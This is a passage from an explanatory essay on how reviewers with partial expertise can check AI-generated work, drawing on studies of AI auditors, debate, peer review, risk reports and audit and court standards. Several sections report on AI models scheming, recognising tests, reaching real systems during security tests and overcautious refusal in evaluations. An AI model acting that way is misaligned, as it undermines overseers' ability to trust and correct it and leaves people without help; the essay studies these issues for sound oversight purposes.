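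People scored 55% alone and 71% after conversing with the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had simply changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both.

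Half of the participants had first read arguments by GPT-4 for both answers. Reading these made no clear difference to their overall score, but they did better on the questions where the model's original answer was wrong. A manager could similarly ask for the best case against the forecast before discussing it.

People had far more time in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers by GPT-4, of which 75% were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also had lists of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list for a question about translating "cry" into Lojban included checking the two candidate words in a dictionary. The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead to anything useful.

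On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people felt reassured whenever they confirmed any part of an answer, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements. The manager would make the same mistake if they trusted the forecast's margin of error more after checking that its product names were right.

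Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored about 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored below 60%. A group of ten is too small to show that people do better without AI.

Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. A newer model would give fewer wrong answers to catch, but people would also have more reason to defer to it. It matters more for a partly expert reviewer that the researchers chose questions participants were unlikely to know anything about. They also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022 and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. That seems right for facts in textbooks,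 but general training won't supply facts about a particular business, such as a hotel chain's payment for 400 chairs last May.

Dividing the work may therefore be better than having the manager and the AI system judge the same thing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results, but it suits a reviewer who knows the customers and an AI system that can read the code.

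### What AI reviewers notice

Scientific peer review gives a good idea of what human and AI reviewers each notice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists grade 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was important and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

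| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but they spent less of their reviews on trivial points. The comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look slightly better than they are, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviews averaged almost nine, and people who list everything will include more small points. The study graded only the criticisms reviewers made, and nobody had a complete list of the papers' faults, so the table doesn't show what share of the faults any reviewer caught.

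The scientists' comments help to explain the differences. They complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the research centre CERN keeps such details internally and that nobody expects the paper's authors to release them. The AI reviewers also often reported that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, but the correction was in lines 489 to 496.

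An outsider could settle the second complaint by searching the paper, but settling the first would require knowing particle physics or asking someone who does. The roles are partly reversed in the manager's case, because the manager knows what is normal in the furniture trade. If an AI reviewer objects that the forecast treats May differently from August, the manager can explain why it should.

The scientists often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One scientist admitted to seldom reading the code because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should add to a human panel but not replace it. They have since released their own AI reviewing service, so they may have a reason to oversell AI reviewers, but this conclusion hardly exaggerates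 what such services can do.

### False flags

Checking an AI auditor's false alarms can take a reviewer all the time the auditor was supposed to save. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measured false alarms from CrossAudit, a product that uses one company's model to check work by another company's model. In the test on scientific code, the auditor checked each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any of those checks found a serious fault. The auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs but also 69% of the correct ones.

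The instructions caused part of the trouble. Each program carried out one step of a larger problem, but the instructions described the whole problem, so the auditor sometimes faulted a program for not solving all of it. When new instructions named the single step, the auditor flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are defective. With the original instructions, the auditor would flag about 725 programs, and 9% of those it passed would be defective. With the new ones, it would flag about 434, and 10% of those it passed would be defective. A pass is about equally reliable either way, but the new instructions leave far fewer flagged programs to check. Some of the "correct" programs may have had faults, because the label meant only that they had passed the benchmark's tests.

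The AI auditor was most useful where a simpler check could not work. For another test, the study prepared 74 faulty reports of scientific results. In 49, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, while in the other 25 all three contained the same false value. Software that traced each number to its source caught all 49 disagreements but none of the other 25 faults. The auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code, and 21 of those flags rested on sound reasoning. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1,000. It also flagged 12 of another 74 reports that were supposed to be sound, but eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how the study had prepared the reports.

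On tables of scientific data, software with fixed rules found 92 of 140 planted faults, the auditor found 65, and together they found 112. In one table, the rules missed an entry that somebody had converted to a different unit. The auditor noticed that this entry, the average radius of three atoms, was impossibly small compared with the spread of their sizes. But the auditor didn't flag any of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which anyone can find with a spreadsheet.

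These figures are best read as a developer's tests of its own product. The study used CrossAudit's own prompts and rules throughout. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the experiments under the direction of the paper's only author, and no person graded any of the results. The paper discloses this and reports many unflattering results, but nobody without a stake in the product has repeated the tests yet.

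### One critic is enough

The manager could also have two AI systems argue and then judge between them. Researchers call this debate and hope it will let a weak judge supervise stronger systems, because finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than producing the argument. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and less when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

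Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the harder situation, in which the judge can see everything. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions with only the first model's argument. Adding a critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

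In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. In one of these two pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

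These conditions are more a promising hypothesis than a rule because they rest on only five pairings. Every participant was also an AI model, but a human judge could easily fall into the same habit. If a second system objects that the forecast counts April's promotion twice, the manager should look up the promotion in the sales data rather than just note that the two systems disagree.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique, and having a second model argue for its own solution was no substitute for the critique. So the manager can ask another system for its objections once and spend the remaining time checking them.

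### Does an auditor only move the dependence?

A sceptic could object that none of this removes the original problem, because a manager who can't judge the code can't judge an AI auditor's opinion of it either. A second auditor could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second.

This matters less when the auditor reports something the manager can check. Suppose it reports that the forecast gives model C's error on chairs as 8.4%, while row 3 of the results file has 11.2%. Once the manager has opened the file and looked, the auditor's reliability no longer matters, as with a pair of factors. The auditor has still saved the manager a search. The audit agent may have helped Queen and colleagues' reviewers in the same way.

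The manager can check some findings with a little help. If the auditor reports that line 88 of the script deletes every order above 100 chairs, someone who reads code can confirm it in a minute, and the manager can then say why it is a mistake. Other findings require expert judgement even when the auditor gives their location. If the auditor objects that the formula for the margin of error treats neighbouring weeks as independent, the manager can find the formula but can't tell whether the objection is sound or how much it matters. The manager still depends on the auditor or a statistician, but can now ask the statistician a precise question that doesn't require reviewing the whole forecast.

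The objection is strongest when the auditor reports that everything is fine, because no line in any file shows the absence of errors. The manager then has only the auditor's catch rate to go on, and it can be low. In CrossAudit's test on ordinary short programs, eight readings flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. If 20% of programs were defective before the audit, 17% of those that passed would still be defective.

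The manager can make a favourable report easier to check by asking the auditor to list each item it examined, with the file, the line and the value it found. Anyone can then look up a few entries at random. CrossAudit similarly requires a model to name the source of each number in a report, and ordinary software confirms that the number appears in that source. But an accurate list of completed checks can still omit an important one.

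### When auditors agree

Several favourable reports are also less reassuring when the reviewers tend to miss the same problems. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had raised, and three together raised 46%. If each had missed points independently, the three would have raised about 61%. Some of the shortfall may be because certain points are hard for any reviewer to notice, but a manager relying on the reviewers' agreement would still miss those points. The study also found that pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different human reviewers.

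Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do most of their literature review, then checked samples with an agent built on a different family of models. The results agreed closely, but the researchers warn that, for the same reason, this agreement does not establish that the work is accurate.

In the CrossAudit study, 20 readings by three models failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective short programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written instructions did not specify what the program should do in the case that went wrong. If that is right, more auditors would not have helped much, but someone who knew what the program was for might have. For example, an auditor that hasn't been told whether a forecast should include bulk orders can't work it out from the code, but the manager can answer without reading any code.

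In the same study, the auditor received the wrong programs for 384 readings, and several automatic checks missed the mistake. The checks confirmed that each program was identical in every version of the experiment, which was true because every version contained the same wrong program. The AI agent running the study finally noticed that a program on its screen gave the correct output when it was supposed to give a wrong one. The paper concludes that the errors most likely to remain are those that look right to a language model.

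The way out of the regress is to test the auditor on known errors. The manager could copy the folder, plant ten mistakes in the copy and see how many the auditor reports. Mistakes about products and dates are easy to plant, and a statistician could add some statistical ones in much less time than a full review would take. Ten mistakes make a small test, and an auditor that catches only three errors in four would still find all ten about 6% of the time. But if it finds only two, the manager knows not to assume that work is correct because the auditor reported no errors in it.

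The folder already contains one real mistake the manager knows about, the deletion of the hotel chain's order. The manager can ask the auditor to review the forecast without mentioning the deletion. If the auditor misses it, the auditor has probably missed other things too. If the auditor finds it, the manager learns less about the margin of error, because an auditor can notice missing orders and still overlook a bad formula.

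## Can a reviewer judge what the evidence shows as a whole?

Suppose somebody restores the hotel chain's orders and reruns the program. The manager, a statistician and an AI auditor then check everything in the folder and find that the data are complete, every number comes from the right run, and the code does what the report describes. The program still predicts a rise of 8%, and its error on last spring's sales is now 11%. The forecast is still a weak reason to order more chairs, because a program that typically misses by 11% could easily predict a rise of 8% when sales will fall slightly. If its errors follow the usual bell curve and are too high as often as too low, there is about a 30% chance that sales will fall. The manager can see that the forecast is weak just by comparing the 8% with the 11%, and both figures may be on the first page of the report.

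Published research can have the same gap between accurate findings and the conclusion. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) criticises a paper in which researchers at Anthropic measured how consistent AI models' answers were over many attempts at the same problem. They found that errors became more scattered as problems got harder, and concluded that future AI systems would sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements but not the conclusion, because the measurements come from tests with known right answers and the conclusion is about open-ended work with no answer key. Kinne adds that peer review in machine learning checks the mathematics and isn't designed to check this kind of inference. The conclusion may still be true, but a reader who can't follow the statistics could ask how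 much they can learn about real work from test questions.

A test can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from Anthropic's advice on testing. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people in a crisis without help. Someone who has worked on a helpline might notice this problem sooner than a specialist in measurement.

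### The best of twenty

Accurate records can mislead when someone has chosen which ones to report. Suppose 20 versions of the forecasting program differ only in their random starting numbers, so none is better than the others. Their test errors average 12%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are roughly normally distributed and the program reports only the best version, the reported error will typically be about 10%, even though that version is no better than the rest.

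For n runs whose results follow a bell curve, the best is expected to be this many standard deviations better than the average:

n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run falls below x. The formula weights each possible value of the best run by the chance that the other n − 1 runs all fall below it.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Reported error if the average is 12% |
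|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |

With 20 runs, the report will probably give an error of about 10.1%, and the log will show the same figure. A reader who thought this was the only run would calculate about a 3% chance of getting a result that good by luck, when the chance of getting at least one in 20 runs is almost 50%.

Once the manager has found the other 19 runs in the log, they still have to decide how much of the improvement is real. Usually some versions are a little better than others. If s is the standard deviation due to luck and t is the standard deviation of the true differences, the real share of the winner's lead is on average

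t² ÷ (t² + s²).

Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of half a point and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 will look about 2.1 points better than average, but only a fifth of that, or 0.4 points, will be real.

The simplest check is to run the winning version again with new random numbers. If its lead was luck, the new result will probably be close to the average. Rerunning it doesn't help if it happened to suit the months in the test, because it will suit them again. The manager then needs a test on months that weren't used to choose the winner.

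*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that seem to work. The differences between competing methods in published papers were smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, common practice identified the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Mistakes also accumulated, because each round started from the previous round's winner. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is recognising improvements, since agents already propose good ones. A reviewer who hears that an agent improved a program over 30 rounds should therefore ask how the final version compares with the original in several new runs.

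### What nobody looked at

People often overlook what is missing from a page, and a company can do the same when it searches its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access.

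The scan relied on a search by AI agents that missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Even a perfect reading of the original 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed the fourth incident. A reviewer with no knowledge of computer security could have asked how Anthropic chose the transcripts and what it had left out. They might not have been able to judge a technical answer, but asking for a complete list would still have been useful. Anthropic found the missing records because it had to assemble them for an outsider.

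### When does splitting the judgement help?

A reviewer who can't weigh all the evidence at once may be able to divide the question into smaller ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers how far this would help people supervise AI agents that research alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents' work would lead to an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.

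Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify the answer, as with a proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Splitting a hard task produces some crisp parts, such as whether an experiment's code is correct, but also leaves questions of judgement. One of their examples is how relevant an experiment on a specially prepared model is to whether a different model is scheming. An assessment that gets this wrong can reach the wrong conclusion even if every result it cites is accurate.

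They argue that splitting a question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. That condition is too weak when the conclusion depends on every part being right. Suppose a reviewer would judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time, and can split it into five parts that they would each judge correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will get all five right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. They would need to judge each part correctly more than 93% of the time for splitting to help. This estimate is pessimistic because some mistakes may not affect the conclusion, but answering many slightly easier questions does not guarantee a better answer.

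Splitting is more promising when different people can judge different parts. The manager can judge whether the results of a test on autumn sales are likely to hold in spring, and a statistician can check whether the formula for the margin of error is sound.

Someone then has to recombine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all share an assumption about how such systems work. Invented figures can illustrate how much the shared assumption matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's test always gives a good result if the system is safe and gives a good result half the time if it is scheming. If the ten tests are independent and all give good results, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

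Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming after ten good results is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher, even though no paper contains an error. A hundred good results would still leave it at about 1 in 41. Testing the assumption would therefore be far more useful than commissioning another paper. A reviewer can ask which assumptions the experiments share without understanding the experiments themselves.

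Bowkis and colleagues point out that asking the AI system which few papers matter most makes the evidence easier to combine, but requires the reviewer to trust the system's judgement of what is important. They also expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's, partly because training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones those judges miss. An agent might also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers were looking for.

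The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, so how often this happens is uncertain. Its case is strongest where nobody can safely wait to see whether the conclusion was right. The manager will know by June whether the forecast was right, and a bad one will cost the firm some money, but people who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may find out only after they have released it.

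### Can AI models judge which research is worth doing?

If the remaining questions need judgement, an AI model might be able to supply it. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to predict experts' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. An AI model had written the proposals in answer to questions such as why a system's defences did well in tests but failed in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

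Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched that of others 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built the test from confident judgements in which the two scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

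Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, matched the experts' answers 60% of the time. That could be luck, because the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60% too, given that a guesser's score on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same experts' preferences, so the same luck could have helped it twice. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of 50%, so none was clearly better than a guesser.

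Some of the models' mistakes are easy to look for. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A manager who asks an AI system which of two forecasts has better evidence can check for the first mistake by asking again with the order reversed. If the system then picks the other forecast, its judgment of the two is unstable.

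The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. Anthropic defends this choice by arguing that the hardest tasks have no other standard, and that cases where people agree are the best available. A commenter under an online summary of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the paper's figure of 150 minutes for every 15 proposals. More time might have changed the experts' preferences and the models' scores. The proposals also had no results yet, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well anyone would weigh a finished experiment. It does suggest that a reviewer should check how well an AI model does that task before handing it over.

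### Agreeing for different reasons

Outside experts have tried to judge the whole body of evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its own models published in August. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that the models might act on aims nobody intended, was low. One of its argument's eight main claims was that the models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere and that nobody had noticed.

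Four claims supported that one. The company's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and its knowledge of how it had trained the current models, each made it "somewhat unlikely". None of the four is as strong as "very unlikely", so the extra confidence has to come from combining them. That is reasonable if the claims could fail only separately, but a reader can see from the headings alone that they might fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine several of the claims.

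Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, without altering their conclusions.

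Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The difference in reasons matters because it affects whether the conclusion will hold for later models. If good training makes a model safe, the next model may be safe as well, but if a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, a more capable one needs a new safety argument. Somebody who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

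The withheld examples made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could not have reached that view. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi judged the report favourably, assuming that it hadn't left out the worst. Outsiders often have to make assumptions like this, and it helps to state them openly, as thezvi did, so that others can check them.

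METR had previously accepted reports' conclusions for its own reasons. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk that AI would dangerously speed up its own development, but judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

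Reviewers who get more access still have to use judgement. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's main report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

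The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR was unsure. METR explains in the German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the removed evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and cannot develop standards while it depends on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Publishing the evidence would let people see whether other experts weigh it differently, though it would not show them how to weigh it.

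### What a partial expert can still ask

A reviewer who can't weigh all the evidence can ask what else would explain it. Good training would explain why a model had never caused a catastrophe, but so would limited ability, and METR's reviewers thought limited ability mostly explained it. In the furniture forecast, the program may have predicted a rise because sales dipped last April and then recovered. If the firm had run out of chairs that month, sales recovered because new stock arrived, not because demand grew. The warehouse supervisor can find the delivery dates, and somebody can rerun the forecast with that month corrected.

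A reviewer can also look for tests the producer didn't run. The manager could ask for every version the program tried, then request any obvious test that isn't on the list. If all the tests use the last two years of sales, for instance, the forecast hasn't been tested on a spring as wet as the one three years ago. There may be a good reason for leaving out a test, such as a change in the product range. But an AI system can often run the missing test with little effort, and refusing to do so would be hard to justify before a large order.

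Finally, the manager can ask what result would have counted against the forecast, preferably before seeing any more results, because almost anything is easy to explain afterwards. The manager can check this by having the program forecast each of the past five springs, using only the sales from before each one. If it predicts a rise every time, although sales rose in three of those years and fell in two, it would have predicted a rise whatever was going to happen, so this year's prediction is no reason to order more chairs.

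## What do auditors and courts require before relying on a specialist's work?

Auditors and judges had to rely on work they could only partly check long before AI, and both professions have written rules for doing so. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, but some of the figures in them come from specialists in other fields. O'Reilly's *AU-C 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Specialist* gives examples such as an actuary's estimate of retirement benefits, a petroleum engineer's estimate of oil reserves and an appraiser's valuation of property.

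Many countries follow *International Standard on Auditing 620* (ISA 620), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion even when using an expert's work. An auditor who finds that work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence, but normally can't mention the expert in a clean audit report. Amendments for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 align ISA 620 with new ethics rules on outside experts, but the IAASB did not review the rest of the standard (IAASB, 2026).

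### What the auditor has to check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the audit rules for US listed companies. Its *AS 1210* covers specialists whom the auditor hires. The auditor first looks at the specialist's licence, reputation and experience with this type of work, and can't use anyone without enough skill. The auditor also looks for ties to the company, such as shares, a job or a relative there. If the specialist has such ties, the auditor must test more of the work or hire someone else. These rules require auditors to check credentials and interests, two of Goldman's five sources of evidence.

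The auditor and the specialist must also agree on and record who will test the company's data, who will evaluate the important assumptions and who will evaluate the methods. The auditor then compares the specialist's report with the other evidence and with their own knowledge of the company. The auditor usually has to do more work if the report contradicts that evidence, contains disclaimers, or uses unfounded assumptions or an unsuitable method.

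ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the source data are relevant, complete and accurate, and whether the assumptions and methods are reasonable. The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to set the task and judge whether the result is adequate. The standard therefore requires partial expertise, but it doesn't explain how someone with only that much knowledge would recognise an unsuitable method.

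Suppose the furniture firm owns its warehouse and reports the building's current value as £5 million in its accounts. The auditor hires a valuer to produce an independent figure. The valuer multiplies the building's 40,000 square feet by a market rent of £8 per square foot to get £320,000 a year, then divides by 6.4%, the annual return that buyers expect from such buildings. The result is also £5 million.

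| Part of the valuation | What the auditor can check | What the auditor accepts from the valuer |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | The building's plans, or a new measurement | Nothing |
| Market rent | Whether the lettings used for comparison took place at the stated rents | How this warehouse compares with them |
| Expected return | Whether the sales used for comparison took place at the stated prices | Which rate suits this warehouse |
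| Method | The arithmetic, and whether valuers commonly use the method | Whether it suits this warehouse |

The two valuations agree, but both may have used the floor area in the firm's records. If that figure wrongly includes a 2,000-square-foot open loading bay, the correct value is £4.75 million. The auditor can find this mistake by checking a plan of the building. If the right return is 6.75% instead of 6.4%, the warehouse is worth about £4.74 million, so the error is nearly the same size, but the auditor can't confirm the right rate from any document.

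The auditor can still ask why the valuer left out a cheaper sale nearby. They may also know something the valuer doesn't, for example that the firm's directors have discussed the closure of the access road. Otherwise, they accept the 6.4% largely because a qualified and independent person chose it. Neither standard includes a measure of how many bad valuations these checks catch.

### The judge as gatekeeper

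Judges have a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit wants an expert to testify. Lawyers have long feared that juries give experts too much weight (Saks, 2023), so the judge screens the testimony first. US federal courts used to test scientific evidence by whether the relevant field generally accepted the expert's method, which let judges defer to scientists.

The Supreme Court changed this in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case brought by families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. Judges now had to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was sound. The court suggested several factors to consider:

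- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- the method's known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements. The expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show it is more likely than not that these requirements are met.

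Some of the *Daubert* factors still let a judge rely on other people's assessments. For example, a judge who doesn't understand a study can still check whether a journal published it. When the Bendectin case returned to a lower court in 1995, Judge Kozinski acknowledged that publication doesn't guarantee trustworthy testimony, but treated it as a significant sign that research meets minimal standards (Haack, 2007, *Peer Review and Publication*). None of the families' experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, and the court ruled against the families again. But publication is a weak safeguard against false data, as Carlisle found.

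### Can a lay judge choose rationally?

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer argued that a lay judge or jury has no rational way to choose between competing experts. He opens with an example in which mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and somebody suggests letting twelve people who aren't mathematicians hear both sides and decide.

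The jurors lack the training to judge the arguments. Looking for contradictions may not help, because both sides may be consistent. A confident manner is a poor guide because it is easy to fake. Both sides may also have excellent credentials, and deciding which credentials matter takes some knowledge of the field. Brewer concludes that the jurors' choice will often be arbitrary, which is unfair to the losing side, and that someone with both scientific competence and legal authority should decide instead.

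Anthropic's Lean proof has since established that the theorem is true, but not that Wiles's own argument was correct. Few courtroom disputes can be settled by a proof that a machine can check.

Under Rule 702, a judge decides whether each expert's opinion rests on enough data and a reliable method, which is a narrower question than which expert is right. Suppose an expert testifies that a solvent made a factory worker ill, and relies on a study of people who breathed in a hundred times as much. A judge can see that gap without knowing any chemistry, and can ask what justifies the comparison. The opposing side's expert has a strong incentive to point it out, and the first expert can respond during cross-examination, when the other side's lawyer questions the witness.

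Beecher-Monas's *Intellectual Due Process* (2000) gives judges a primer on assessing science in this way. She argues that many judges neglect the science and use convenient rules instead, so they reject uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless claims. Brewer could cite the same failures as proof that judges aren't capable of assessing science. But if she is right that the cause is neglect, better training should help.

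The reply doesn't cover cases where two competent experts draw different conclusions from the same good data. If the judge or jury can't tell which expert is right, the side with the burden of proof loses. This settles the case without anyone having to know the answer, so Brewer's objection still holds for such disputes.

### The stalled rule for AI evidence

When an expert relies on AI output in a US federal court, Rule 702 applies to the expert's testimony. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when somebody who merely ran a facial recognition program testifies that it found a match. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to the same four reliability requirements as a human expert's opinion.

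The rule isn't in force and may never be. After receiving mixed comments on its first draft, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised it in May 2026 but decided to study it further instead of seeking another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. At a meeting in October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were close to shelving the project.

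Critics object to the rule for different reasons. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, argued that the first version could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data. Others feared that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. Some worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, but law professor Andrea Roth replied that the current rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

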